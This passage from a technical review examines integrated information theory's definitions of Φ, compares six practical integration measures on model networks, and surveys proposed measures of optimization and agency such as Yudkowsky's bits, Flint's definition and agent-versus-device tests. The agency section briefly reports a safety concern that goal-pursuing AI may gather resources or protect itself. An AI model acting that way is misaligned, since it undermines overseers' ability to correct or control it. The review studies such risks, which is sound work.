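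Tononi replied with a 14-page essay. Aaronson recounts in *Giulio Tononi and Me* that Tononi agreed that a large enough network of XOR gates is conscious under the theory, and added that even a flat square grid of them would be. Aaronson estimated that a grid of $n$ gates has a Φ of about $\sqrt{n}$, while the Φ of a single line of gates stays small however long it is.

Tononi defended this conclusion by arguing that theories of consciousness should be judged by facts about the brain, not by common sense. For example, removing the cerebellum hardly affects our consciousness, and the theory explains why. He also argued that seeing a blank wall is a richly structured experience, with countless locations and distances, and that a grid has the right causal structure to account for it. The preprint of the 2023 version later cites grid-like areas at the back of the cortex as the likely basis of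 our experience of space.

Aaronson answered that a definition of consciousness has to agree with the clearest cases, just as a thermometer has to show that boiling water is hotter than ice. He pointed out that Tononi treats it as an established fact that the cerebellum is unconscious, but denies that status to the claim that the grid is unconscious. If the structure of what we experience when we see a wall counts in favour of a grid being conscious, the structure of what we experience when we see a rope should count in favour of a line of gates being conscious.

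Tononi's case for integration began with the claim that nobody would believe a camera to be conscious. If that judgement can support the theory, the equally common judgement that Aaronson's grid of XOR gates is not conscious should count against it. This does not prove that the grid is unconscious, and a good theory may overturn some intuitions. Revising the formula is unlikely to remove the objection, because Tononi accepted the conscious grid as a consequence of the theory and did not blame an outdated definition.

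### When Φ has no value, or several

The theory treats Φ as a basic physical property, like mass or charge, so Φ should have one definite value for every physical system. In *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, Barrett and Mediano (2019) found three reasons why the 2014 version does not.

The earth mover's distance requires a distance between states. For binary elements, this can be the number of elements that differ, but elements with more states allow several choices. If one element differs by 3 units and another by 4, the distance could be the sum of the differences (7), the straight-line distance (5), or the larger difference (4). The theory gives no reason to prefer any of these.

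Second, the calculation begins by making all states equally likely, which is impossible for a variable with infinitely many values and no precise limits, like a neuron's voltage. Measures built for recorded data, such as those compared in *Measuring Integrated Information*, can avoid this problem by using observed statistics, but Barrett and Mediano think a fundamental quantity cannot depend on what someone happened to record.

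Third, the definition assumes that the next state depends only on the present one, but at many levels of description, brain activity also depends on earlier states. Because the theory requires searching all possible levels for the one with the highest Φ, the final value is undefined if Φ is undefined at any level.

The 2023 version removes much of the first problem, since intrinsic information requires only probabilities, not a distance between states. The other two remain. Albantakis and colleagues assume a finite number of states, separate time steps and a next state that depends only on the present one. The preprint lists a possible conflict between such assumptions and current physics as one way the theory might be wrong. Barrett and Mediano suggest a more radical alternative, a definition based on continuous fields such as the brain's electromagnetic field.

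Jake Hanson and Sara Walker showed that the 2014 Φ can lack a unique value even for small binary networks. Calculating Φ involves selecting the cause and the effect with the highest φ for each group of elements, but in a symmetrical network several causes or effects may tie for the highest value. Each choice gives a different conceptual structure and possibly a different Φ. For some networks, one choice gives zero and another gives a positive number, so the theory implies both that the network is conscious and that it is not.

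The 2023 version has explicit rules for ties, set out in an appendix to the preprint. If several cause or effect states tie, the rules select the one that gives the highest $\varphi_s$, then, if a tie remains, the one that gives the highest Φ. Any states still tied after that should generally produce identical structures from the system's point of view. If two overlapping systems tie for the highest $\varphi_s$, neither is a complex, and the next-best system without such a tie takes their place.

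These rules answer Hanson and Walker's objection in most cases, but they have odd results. If two systems tie, neither is a complex, yet the slightest strengthening of one would make it a complex. In 2023, Albantakis and colleagues also reversed Balduzzi and Tononi's 2008 rule for tied cuts, choosing the cut with the highest undivided value instead of the lowest. For the two elements that copy each other, cutting one connection or both gives the same value relative to the number of connections, so $\varphi_s$ is 2 ibits under the 2023 rule and would be 1 under the 2008 rule. On Aaronson's first system, his formula would give $2\log_2 p$ with the 2008 rule, however long the list, and $n\log_2 p$ with the 2023 rule. Albantakis and colleagues justify their choice by the principle that what exists is what exists the most. They justify searching for the weakest cut by the opposite principle, that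 nothing exists more than the least it exists.

### Brain data without Φ

Experiments on brains have not helped to choose between the definitions, because nobody can calculate Φ for a brain. The number of cuts, groups and relations grows so fast with the size of the system that, according to the preprint, a full analysis is possible only for idealized systems of a few units. Researchers have used rough substitutes. In one line of work, they stimulate the cortex with magnetic pulses and measure the electrical response, which helps to distinguish conscious from unconscious people. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* counts this as substantial support. But these results support the general link between consciousness and integrated, varied activity, which all four definitions share.

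The same is true of an adversarial collaboration published in *Nature* in 2025, in which supporters of rival theories agreed on predictions before the experiments began. The Cogitate Consortium tested integrated information theory against global neuronal workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex plays an important role in this. They recorded brain activity in 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols for different lengths of time. They tested where the brain held information about what people saw, whether activity lasted as long as the image was shown, and which areas synchronized.

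Integrated information theory predicted lasting activity and synchronization at the back of the cortex. The researchers found activity there that tracked how long an image stayed on the screen, but not the lasting synchronization. The workspace theory also failed an important test, because the prefrontal cortex generally showed no burst of activity when the image disappeared. The study did not compute Φ by any definition. It tested predictions from integrated information theory's broader claims about brain anatomy, so the results could support or weaken those claims but could not favour any of the 2004, 2014 or 2023 formulas over the others.

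### Progress or drift

The revisions are arguably progress. Each one came with stated reasons and formulas precise enough for outsiders to find faults in. The 2008 version added time, the 2014 version dealt with parts that are affected by others but don't affect them, and the 2023 version removed an arbitrary distance measure and many ties. The 2023 version also includes a proof that three stated conditions lead to a single measure, a kind of proof that most proposals for measuring complexity lack.

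But the proof covers only one ingredient. The conditions do not determine how to compare cuts of different sizes or what to do with ties, and they do not justify treating the amount of consciousness as a sum over distinctions and relations. Aaronson asked in 2014 why Φ needed so many upgrades if the postulates determined its form. According to the preprint, the axioms and postulates first appeared explicitly in the 2014 version, ten years after the first formula, and the 2023 version reworded them. The formulas therefore cannot all have been deduced from the same fixed set of axioms and postulates.

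Agreement between versions is weak evidence too. Tononi is an author of all four, and Larissa Albantakis worked on the last two, so the shared value of zero for the copying pair does not show that independent researchers reached the same conclusion. It would be better evidence if a group independent of Tononi derived the 2023 formula from the axioms.

The explanations of brain data have also changed much less than the mathematics. Tononi in 2004 and Oizumi and colleagues in 2014 both attributed the cerebellum's small role in consciousness to its independent modules, although their definitions differ on whether a one-way chain is conscious. Since the explanation stayed the same when the definition changed, it does not depend on the details of the formula and cannot confirm them. It seems fairest to treat the four versions as separate hypotheses about what integration is, and to regard the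 later ones as more precise but not yet better supported by evidence.

Evidence that favors one definition over another will be hard to find where the definitions differ most. A network with feedback and a suitably built network without it can give the same answers to every question over a limited period, including questions about what they experience. The 2014 and 2023 definitions assign the network without feedback a value of zero, while the 2004 definition can assign it a high value. The networks' answers would not show which definition is right.

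## Six practical measures of integrated information compared on the same networks

Nobody can calculate the official Φ for a brain, so neuroscientists need substitutes to measure integration in real recordings. Calculating Φ would take too much computation, and it would also require putting the brain into every possible state to find out what each one leads to. A recording shows only the states the brain enters by itself, so the substitutes rely on the statistics of those states.

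*Integrated information theory* argues against calling these substitutes approximations. An approximation needs a known limit on its error, and nobody can state one for a quantity that has no defined value for a brain. The review instead calls them "proxies", just as GDP is a proxy for a country's standard of living.

### How one formula became two

Most of the substitutes descend from the 2008 definition, which compares what the whole system's present reveals about its past with what the parts reveal separately. Suppose that a system $X$ has two parts, $A$ and $B$, and let the subscripts 0 and 1 stand for past and present. Averaged over all present states, the 2008 quantity can take either of two forms:

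$$\Phi_{\text{WMS}} = I(X_0;X_1) - I(A_0;A_1) - I(B_0;B_1)$$

$$\tilde\Phi = H(A_0\mid A_1) + H(B_0\mid B_1) - H(X_0\mid X_1)$$

The first is the information lost by splitting the system, and the second is the uncertainty gained. Mutual information is entropy minus the uncertainty that remains, so the two forms differ by

$$\tilde\Phi - \Phi_{\text{WMS}} = H(A_0)+H(B_0)-H(X_0) = I(A_0;B_0)$$

If all past states are equally likely, $A_0$ and $B_0$ are independent and the difference is zero. In a recording, the parts are usually correlated, so the two forms give different numbers. Adam Barrett and Anil Seth presented both as practical measures in 2011. The first is now called whole-minus-sum integrated information, and the second is stochastic interaction, which Nihat Ay had introduced earlier for other purposes.

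Two examples in Tegmark's *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) show how much the measures can differ. In the first, two bits always equal each other and never change. The whole carries 1 bit of information about its past, but so does each part, so the whole-minus-sum measure is $1-1-1=-1$ bit. Stochastic interaction is zero. In the second, the two bits still equal each other, but a new coin flip sets both at every step. The present carries no information about the past, so the whole-minus-sum measure is zero, while stochastic interaction is 1 bit. The 2008 formula gives zero in both cases. Tegmark considers it debatable whether the second pair is integrated, since no information flows between the bits but the same information flows into both.

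### Four more measures

Pedro Mediano, Seth and Barrett compared these two measures with four others in *Measuring Integrated Information*, a preprint from 2018.

Integrated synergy, $\psi$, is the information about the system's present that the parts' pasts provide only in combination. For the networks in the study, it equals the total minus what the more informative part provides alone:

$$\psi = I(X_0;X_1) - \max\{I(A_0;X_1),\,I(B_0;X_1)\}$$

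Decoder-based integrated information, $\Phi^*$, is the information that an observer loses by using a model that ignores all influence between the parts. If $I^*$ is what the observer can still learn with that model,

$$\Phi^* = I(X_0;X_1) - I^*(X_0;X_1)$$

Geometric integrated information, $\Phi_G$, is the relative entropy between the real system's probabilities $p$ and those of the closest model $q$ in which neither part affects the other's next state:

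$$\Phi_G = \min_q D(p\,\|\,q)$$

The parts of that model may still be correlated at any given moment.

Causal density is the average amount by which each part's past improves predictions of the other part, beyond what the other part's own past reveals:

$$\text{CD} = \tfrac12\big[I(A_0;B_1\mid B_0) + I(B_0;A_1\mid A_0)\big]$$

It comes from Granger causality, a method that economists developed for finding out whether one series of data helps to predict another.

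These measures originally came with different rules for choosing the cut, which would have confounded the comparison. Mediano, Seth and Barrett therefore applied one rule to all six. A network of eight nodes has 127 cuts into two parts, and they considered only the 35 that divide it into equal halves.

### Two nodes with shared noise

The simplest network in the study has two nodes. At each step, a node's new value is 0.4 times the sum of both old values, plus Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise. The noise can be correlated between the two nodes. As this correlation rises, the nodes become more alike, so a measure that is high when a network has both unity and variety should fall.

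The study plots the results as curves. The values below, in bits, follow from its formulas.

| Measure | Independent noise | Noise correlation 0.9 | Approaching 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 0.12 | −0.65 | −0.74 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.30 | 1.24 | infinite |
| Integrated synergy | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Decoder-based | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Geometric | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Causal density | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |

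In this network, the past provides 0.74 bits of information about the present at every noise correlation. When the nodes are nearly identical, each provides almost all of that information alone, and the whole-minus-sum measure subtracts it twice. The measure turns negative at a noise correlation of only about 0.15. The decoder-based measure avoids this problem because its observer can raise the model's probabilities to an adjustable power, which can compensate for counting the same evidence twice.

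The study also varied the coupling between the nodes. Integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density all rose with stronger coupling and fell with more shared noise, as its authors wanted. But in a network of eight nodes, integrated synergy rose slightly with shared noise.

### Six ways to wire eight nodes

The next test kept the noise independent and compared six networks with different wiring. In the one-way ring, each node affects only the next. In the two-way ring, each node affects both neighbors, and the third network adds two long-range shortcuts to this ring. In the fully connected network, every node affects every other. The last two networks, one with equal connection strengths and one with varied strengths, came from an earlier computer search for networks with a high whole-minus-sum value. The study scaled all six to the same overall coupling strength.

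The table gives each network's rank, with 1 as the highest. The last column ranks the networks by small-world index, a standard measure of wiring. The index is high when a node's neighbours tend to connect to one another and any two nodes are a few steps apart.

| Network | Whole-minus-sum; decoder-based | Synergy; geometric | Stochastic interaction; causal density | Small-world index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
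| One-way ring | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Optimized, varied strengths | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Optimized, equal strengths | 3 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Ring with shortcuts | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Two-way ring | 5 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fully connected | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The six measures rank the networks similarly. They produce only three distinct rankings, and the rank correlation between any two of those is at least 0.77, where 1 means identical. But measures that give the same ranking here can behave very differently with shared noise. Stochastic interaction and causal density rank all six networks identically, yet in the two-node network one goes to infinity while the other goes to zero. This difference would not appear in test networks with independent noise.

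The ring has the highest whole-minus-sum value because its nodes are uncorrelated at any given moment, but each passes about 1.2 bits to the next. Cutting the ring into two halves severs two links, so the value is about 2.4 bits. In the fully connected network, the nodes mostly carry the same information. The ring's first place also depends on the scaling, since the two optimized networks have the highest whole-minus-sum values when overall coupling is weaker.

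Mediano, Seth and Barrett report a correlation of about −0.4 between the small-world ranking and the rankings by integrated synergy, the geometric measure, the decoder-based measure and the total information that the past provides about the present. The rankings they print give weaker correlations, −0.2 for three of the four measures and almost zero for the decoder-based one. Either way, these measures don't tend to rank networks higher for having the wiring that network scientists usually call complex. This isn't necessarily a fault, since the small-world index doesn't depend on what the nodes do.

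The study also generated thousands of random networks. Integrated synergy, the geometric measure, the decoder-based measure and causal density were all highest when the average correlation between nodes was intermediate, the familiar peak between order and disorder. The study recommends developing three of these further, leaving out the geometric measure because it hardly responds to shared noise. But in the random networks, the decoder-based measure tended to rise with shared noise, while integrated synergy and causal density fell.

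### Tegmark's 420 options

Tegmark tried to settle the matter by listing the possible measures and discarding the bad ones. His starting point is that a measure of integration should say how badly a system's behaviour fits a model made of two disconnected parts. This leaves four choices:

- how to build the disconnected model (5 options)
- which states to compare, such as the future of the whole or of one part (4)
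- what to treat as known about the present state (3)
- how to measure the difference between two probability distributions (7)

These choices combine to give 420 measures, but most are zero, undefined or identical to others. Only 21 distinct formulas remain if the last choice is mostly fixed to relative entropy.

Tegmark then discarded formulas with serious flaws. Some gave positive values to systems whose parts don't interact, and one was zero for every deterministic system. He rejected the whole-minus-sum measure because it can be negative. Nine candidates remained, and he combined six of them into three by taking the smaller of a value for causes and a value for effects, as the official theory does. This left six measures. He also included the official 2014 measure, though he thought it required too much computation for large systems, which brought the final list to seven.

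Tegmark compared two of the six practical measures, stochastic interaction (in an equivalent form) and the decoder-based measure, on 3,000 randomly generated examples and found similar values. But in the two-node network, the difference between them grows without limit as the noise becomes shared, so testing on random examples again missed a disagreement.

The measures that meet Tegmark's requirements also differ in how they treat one-way influence. In the pair from the previous section in which B copies A, stochastic interaction and the decoder-based measure are both 1 bit. Tegmark's three combined measures are zero because they require influence in both directions. His requirements exclude many poor candidates, but they don't settle whether one-way influence counts as integration, a point on which the 2008 and 2014 definitions of Φ also differ.

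### Sixteen ingredients

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues proposed an explanation for these conflicts in *Beyond integrated information* (2019) and developed it further in *Towards an extended taxonomy of information dynamics via Integrated Information Decomposition* (2021). They started from an existing way of dividing the information that two sources provide about a target into four parts: redundant information, which is available from either source; the unique information of each source, which is available only from that source; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together.

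In a system of two elements, information can take any of these four forms in the past and any of the four in the future, so there are 16 ingredients. For example, information that was unique to A may become unique to B, or synergistic information may end up in a single element.

Three small devices, each with two elements, A and B, all have a whole-minus-sum value of 1 bit, but that bit is a different component of the information in each. In the first, B copies A, while A's next state is a coin flip, so the bit is unique information transferred from A to B. In the second, A switches on if exactly one of the two elements was on, and B's next state is a coin flip, so the bit is synergy that becomes information held by A alone. In the third, both next states are random, except that the number of elements that are on stays odd or stays even, so the bit is synergy that remains synergy.

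Mediano and colleagues worked out which of four measures respond to each ingredient. The table extends this to all six measures, with values in bits calculated from the formulas.

| Measure | B copies A | A compares A and B | Odd or even preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stochastic interaction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated synergy | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Decoder-based | 1 | 1 | 1 |
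| Geometric | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Causal density | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Some devices have integration by one measure and none by another, so rescaling cannot make the measures agree. Mediano and colleagues conclude that the measures do not approximate a single concept, because they add up different quantities.

The decomposition also explains some odd results. The whole-minus-sum measure can be negative because it subtracts information that is redundant in both past and future. Mediano and colleagues add this ingredient back to get a revised measure, $\Phi_R$, which falls to zero in the two-node network instead of below it. Causal density can count one ingredient twice when it sums the information flows between elements. If both elements switch on whenever exactly one of them was on, the flows in the two directions sum to 2 bits, although the past provides only 1 bit about the future.

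### The dispute over redundancy

Standard information theory provides only nine of the 16 equations needed to calculate the ingredients. The other seven depend on a definition of redundancy, and researchers have proposed many. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) explains that each definition divides the same information differently.

A common choice, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to what the less informative source provides. In the pair where A and B copy each other, the two past states together provide 2 bits about the next state, 1 bit each. Minimum mutual information counts 1 bit as redundant, even though A and B provide different bits. The total must be 2 bits, so the remaining bit is counted as synergy, and $\psi$ is 1. For discrete systems, *Measuring Integrated Information* gives a rule by Virgil Griffith and Christof Koch. Under that rule, nothing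 is redundant in this example and $\psi$ is zero.

*Between Hi-Fi and MMI* (2026) compares minimum mutual information with Hi-Fi, a method in which redundancy and synergy can never both be positive. In the two-node network with independent noise, minimum mutual information gives 0.46 bits of redundancy and 0.28 bits of synergy, while Hi-Fi gives 0.18 bits of redundancy and no synergy. The favourable result for integrated synergy in that network therefore depends on the chosen definition.

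The division of the three small devices into different ingredients still holds for any definition that meets a few basic conditions. Mediano and colleagues also repeated their numerical examples with a second definition and got the same results. But they acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a definition that is best in all cases.

Recent work has added options but has not settled the dispute. *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025) works in a setting where the inputs share no information, so redundancy never arises. *DIPHINE* (2026) uses neural networks to estimate the 16 ingredients, but defines them using minimum mutual information. Griffith, who proposed $\psi$ in 2014, introduces four more measures of integration in *Quantifying Spacetime Integration across a Partition with Synergy* (2026).

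Liardi, Blackburne and Mediano (2026), in *An information-geometric formulation of distributed computation*, try to derive synergy from the geometry of probability distributions instead of a chosen redundancy formula. For two sources, they build one model in which only the first source directly informs the target and another in which only the second does. Synergy is the relative entropy between the real system and the closest blend of these models. They still had to choose a rule for blending the models, and they rejected a more obvious one because the resulting parts would not add up to the total information. They applied the method to the brain anatomy of more than 100 mammal species and report a shift towards more distributed computation in the human neocortex.

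### Results on brain data

On real recordings, three of the measures behave similarly but are far from equivalent. *Unifying Pairwise Interactions in Complex Dynamics* (Cliff, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) compared 237 ways of measuring the relationship between two series, using 1,053 datasets that included brain scans, heartbeats, earthquakes and share prices. The geometric measure, the decoder-based measure and stochastic interaction fell into one group with Granger causality. The average similarity within the group was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, higher than for about 95% of all pairs of methods. The scale ignores direction, so two measures that always ranked pairs in opposite orders would score 1.

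A simulation by Mediano and colleagues shows that two measures can lead to opposite conclusions about when brain regions are most integrated. They used a model of whole-brain activity based on maps of human nerve fibres and gradually strengthened the coupling between regions. At one point the average firing rate rose sharply, which is also where the model best matches data from awake people. The whole-minus-sum measure, averaged over pairs of regions, dipped there and was often negative, while $\Phi_R$ peaked.

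*Functional Correspondences in the Human and Marmoset Visual Cortex During Movie Watching* (2025) mapped redundancy and synergy between visual areas using brain recordings from both species. The redundancy maps closely resembled maps of ordinary correlation, but the synergy maps showed a different pattern of connections. Two measures that weight redundancy and synergy differently could therefore identify different areas as strongly connected.

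In *Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks*, Mayama, Akita and colleagues (2025) have since calculated $\Phi_R$ from the electrical spikes of living nerve cells and used it to identify the networks' main complexes. They published the processed spike data, so other researchers can test whether rival measures give the same main complexes.

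## Measures of optimization and agency

AI researchers want to measure how strongly a system optimizes, meaning how reliably it pushes the world towards certain outcomes, and how far it is an agent that pursues goals. The main reason is safety. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn in *Discovering Agents* that a system that pursues a goal competently may go wrong in situations its designers didn't foresee. It may also gather resources or protect itself, because these help with almost any goal. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) want a number to help companies and researchers track how goal-directed their systems are, as they explain in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Some prominent researchers have called for AI that is deliberately not an agent, and checking whether a design had succeeded would require a measure of agency.

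The proposals are easy to compare on a thermostat, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett used as a borderline case of a thing with goals. Suppose a thermostat checks a room once an hour, finds it cold or warm with equal probability, and switches a heater on or off. The hour is comfortable if the heater is on in a cold room or off in a warm one. A working thermostat makes every hour comfortable, one stuck with the heater on makes half of them comfortable, and one with crossed wires makes none comfortable.

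### Counting bits of optimization

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) to measure optimization by the size of the target that a process hits. We rank the possible outcomes by preference, find the probability of doing at least this well without any optimization, and convert it to bits. If $p$ is the baseline distribution and $x$ is the outcome,

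$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \sum_{y\,\succeq\, x} p(y)$$

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 of the possibilities counts as 10 bits of optimization. Random switching would make all ten hours comfortable once in 1,024 tries, so the working thermostat achieves 10 bits. A thermostat that manages eight comfortable hours out of ten achieves 4.2 bits, because random switching does at least that well 56 times in 1,024.

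The count requires a preference order. The thermostat with crossed wires scores zero if we prefer comfort, but 10 bits if we prefer discomfort. Yudkowsky knew that preferences are easy to invent after the fact, since somebody could have wanted any particular sequence of 30 coin flips. He therefore credits a process with a goal only if knowing the goal gives us more information about what the process will do than we need to describe the goal. If a coin always lands heads, saying so already predicts every flip, and adding a goal doesn't improve the prediction.

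The count also requires a baseline. Suppose that in a winter month the room is cold nine hours in ten. The working thermostat still achieves 10 bits in ten hours compared with random switching, but only 1.5 bits compared with a heater left on, which alone would make all ten hours comfortable 35% of the time. Commenting on a later post, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right baseline is essentially the whole problem.

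A high count is not always evidence of an optimizer. A reader of Yudkowsky's post imagined a case in which any optimizer present would reach at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits would then be evidence that no optimizer was present, even though chance alone would do this well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Systems that return to a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations towards a much smaller target set, and keeps doing so when disturbed. This definition uses neither preferences nor baselines. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If somebody overwrites the guess while the program is running, it still reaches the same answer, whereas most software would crash or give a wrong result if its data were changed this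 way.

A ball in a valley is also an optimizing system, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley. Billiard balls are not, because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite is not one either, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. Flint treats optimization as a matter of degree. A robot that moves the ball toward the bottom can lift it over a barrier, so the ball, valley and robot together withstand more kinds of disturbance than the ball and valley alone.

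Flint's definition applies to whole systems, so the system to test is the room, heater and thermostat together. The room moves towards the set temperature from almost any starting temperature, and recovers after someone opens a window. The system is also what Flint calls retargetable, because a tiny change to a digital thermostat's memory gives the system a different target.

But a room with a stuck heater also qualifies. It settles at the temperature where it loses heat as fast as the heater supplies it, and it returns to that temperature after a disturbance. It is less robust, because its final temperature changes with the weather, but it still has a target. *Defining optimization* raises the general problem that most definitions count any system that settles into a stable state, whereas people usually care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive.

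Flint contrasts his emphasis on robustness with Yudkowsky's on improbability. His definition also addresses Daniel Filan's question of whether a person's liver optimizes for money, since a person needs a liver to earn a salary. Yudkowsky's definition might imply that it does. Flint answers that the person and the economy form an optimizing system, and that the question of which part does the optimizing often has no answer. Kenton and colleagues find this unhelpful because they want to know which part of a system is the agent.

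### Conditions for a measure of optimization

In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether optimization could have a standard measure, as information does. They wanted to use utility functions, which give each outcome a number to show how much better one outcome is than another. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by a positive constant, does not change the preferences they represent, so it should not change the amount of optimization.

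Their second post, *Optimisation Measures*, lists six formal conditions. Besides ignoring these two changes of scale, the measure should vary smoothly, be zero when expected utility equals its baseline value, and rise whenever expected utility rises. It should also be an average over outcomes, as entropy is. They proved that the only measures that meet all six conditions are expected utilities with the zero point at the baseline. One example is

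$$\text{OP} = \frac{E_a[u]-E_p[u]}{u(x_1)-u(x_2)}$$

where $E_a$ is the expected value after the action, $E_p$ is the expected value under the baseline, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two fixed reference outcomes. Their informal seventh condition was that the measure should be interesting, and they did not think a rescaled expected utility qualified.

Yudkowsky's count fails several of the conditions. Suppose that three outcomes with utilities 0, 3 and 4 are equally likely in the baseline. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits. Random switching also gets a positive score, averaging half a bit per hour, because a comfortable hour counts as 1 bit and an uncomfortable one as zero.

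They also tried to weight the outcomes in Yudkowsky's formula by their utility above the worst possible outcome. The score then depends on outcomes that cannot happen. A comfortable hour is worth 0 bits if discomfort is the worst outcome on the list, and almost 1 bit if somebody adds a catastrophic fire with a probability of zero. (The posts describe such additions as driving the score down, but with their formula it approaches Yudkowsky's original count.)

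John Wentworth approached the question through data compression. He turned a utility function into a probability distribution, $P_u(x) \propto 2^{u(x)}$, and showed that maximizing expected utility is the same as minimizing the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code designed for $P_u$. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel point out that each bit saved is just one unit of utility gained. Doubling the utility scale therefore doubles the number of bits saved.

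A suggestion from Scott Garrabrant meets every formal condition except averaging. It measures the least disturbance to the baseline $p$ that would have achieved a result at least as good:

$$\text{OP}_G = \min_{q\,:\,E_q[u]\,\ge\, E_a[u]} D(p\,\|\,q)$$

Here $D$ is relative entropy, and a second term covers results that are worse than the baseline. Compared with random switching, a thermostat that is right 80% of the time scores 0.32 bits per hour. A perfect thermostat has an infinite score, because this form of relative entropy is infinite if an outcome has zero probability under $q$ but positive probability under $p$.

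MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended with doubts about the project. They thought that utility functions might already be the right measure, or that optimization might have nothing to do with utility functions. They also suspected that imitating information theory could put form over substance, and that the search for a measure should start from clear uses. Feldman and Crutchfield had asked much the same of people who propose measures of complexity.

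### Universal intelligence and its reference machine

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a different approach in the mid-2000s and defined intelligence as success across all computable environments. Let $\pi$ be a policy, a rule that picks actions based on past observations, and let $V_\mu^\pi$ be the total reward that it can expect in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its universal intelligence is

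$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Simple environments count most, because $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program for the environment $\mu$. Like other quantities based on Kolmogorov complexity, $\Upsilon$ is uncomputable. The working thermostat would probably score low, because its rule earns rewards in environments that resemble our room, and it cannot learn in others.

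That expectation depends on the universal computer used to define $K$. Kolmogorov complexity can differ by a constant $c$ between two computers, and because it appears in an exponent here, an environment's weight can differ by a factor of $2^c$. Hibbard (2008) showed that Legg and Hutter's measure is biased unless something constrains the choice of computer. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that for any computable policy, some universal computer gives it a score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Such a computer puts nearly all the weight on an environment that gives no further reward once the agent departs from that policy.

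The theorem covers the stuck thermostat as well as the working one. The definition allows such a strange computer, even if nobody would choose it, and researchers have no agreed test for a natural one.

### Agent or device

Dennett held that we are entitled to treat something as having beliefs and desires when doing so helps us to predict it. He called this the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a statistical test. An observer explains a system's behaviour $h$ either as a device, which follows a rule linking inputs to outputs, or as an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand,

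$$P(\text{agent}\mid h) = \frac{M_g(h)}{M_g(h)+M_d(h)}$$

where $M_g(h)$ and $M_d(h)$ are the average probabilities that the observer's agent models and device models give to the behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tested this on an object moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each agent model had the single goal of reaching a particular balloon and could make mistakes. The device models reacted only to the square ahead and their own last move. When the object went straight to a balloon, its path was about 900 times as likely under the agent models as under the device models. When it circled for 25 steps, its path was hundreds of millions of times as likely under the device models. The test still attributed a 66-step route to an agent, though the balloon was 36 steps away. For 100 random moves, the test gave a probability of 0.92 to a device, although neither explanation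 fitted well.

In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The test classified it as an agent if the agent models allowed a change of goal, and as a device if they did not, so the result depended on what the observer thought agents could do. Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call their definition relative and the probability subjective.

They describe the thermostat as being "on the knife edge", because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Under their formulas, small changes can decide which description is more probable. Suppose a device has a separate unknown probability of switching the heater on for each possible reading, while an agent seeks comfort and has a single unknown error rate. After ten hours without an error, five of them cold, the probability that the thermostat is an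 agent is 0.77. If the observer also considers three goals that the heater has no effect on, the probability falls to 0.45, because each goal now starts with only a quarter of the weight. With those goals still included, it rises to 0.87 after a hundred hours without an error, half of them cold.

Including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight could avoid such choices, but it limits how strongly any behaviour can count in favour of an agent. A device program can contain a general planning procedure together with a goal, so the device explanation is never longer than the agent explanation by more than the length of that procedure. Penalizing slow programs removes this limit, but Orseau and colleagues warn that almost everything may then look like an agent, because their agent models are not penalized for the computation that planning requires. They suggest penalizing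 complicated goals more heavily to compensate.

### Adapting to a changed world

Kenton and colleagues object that this test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe behaves perfectly for stopping the water. They add that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, there is nothing to compress, so a goal cannot give a shorter description. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently, which excludes the rock because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

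In an example that illustrates the definition, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, but a quarter of the time the mouse slips on ice and goes the opposite way from the one it chose. Choosing right therefore leads it to the cheese 70% of the time. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, the mouse starts choosing left.

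To express this formally, they add variables for the rules behind events, such as the mouse's decision rule $\tilde D$ and the rule $\tilde U$ that determines where the cheese is. The mouse responds to the rule for the cheese if

$$P(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde U = a)) \ne P(\tilde D \mid do(\tilde U = b))$$

for some settings $a$ and $b$, where "do" means that an experimenter imposes the setting. The response must also vanish if the mouse's choice no longer affects anything. A further check separates ends from means. If finding the cheese no longer depends on where the mouse is, the mouse stops adjusting to how slippery the ice is, which shows that it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

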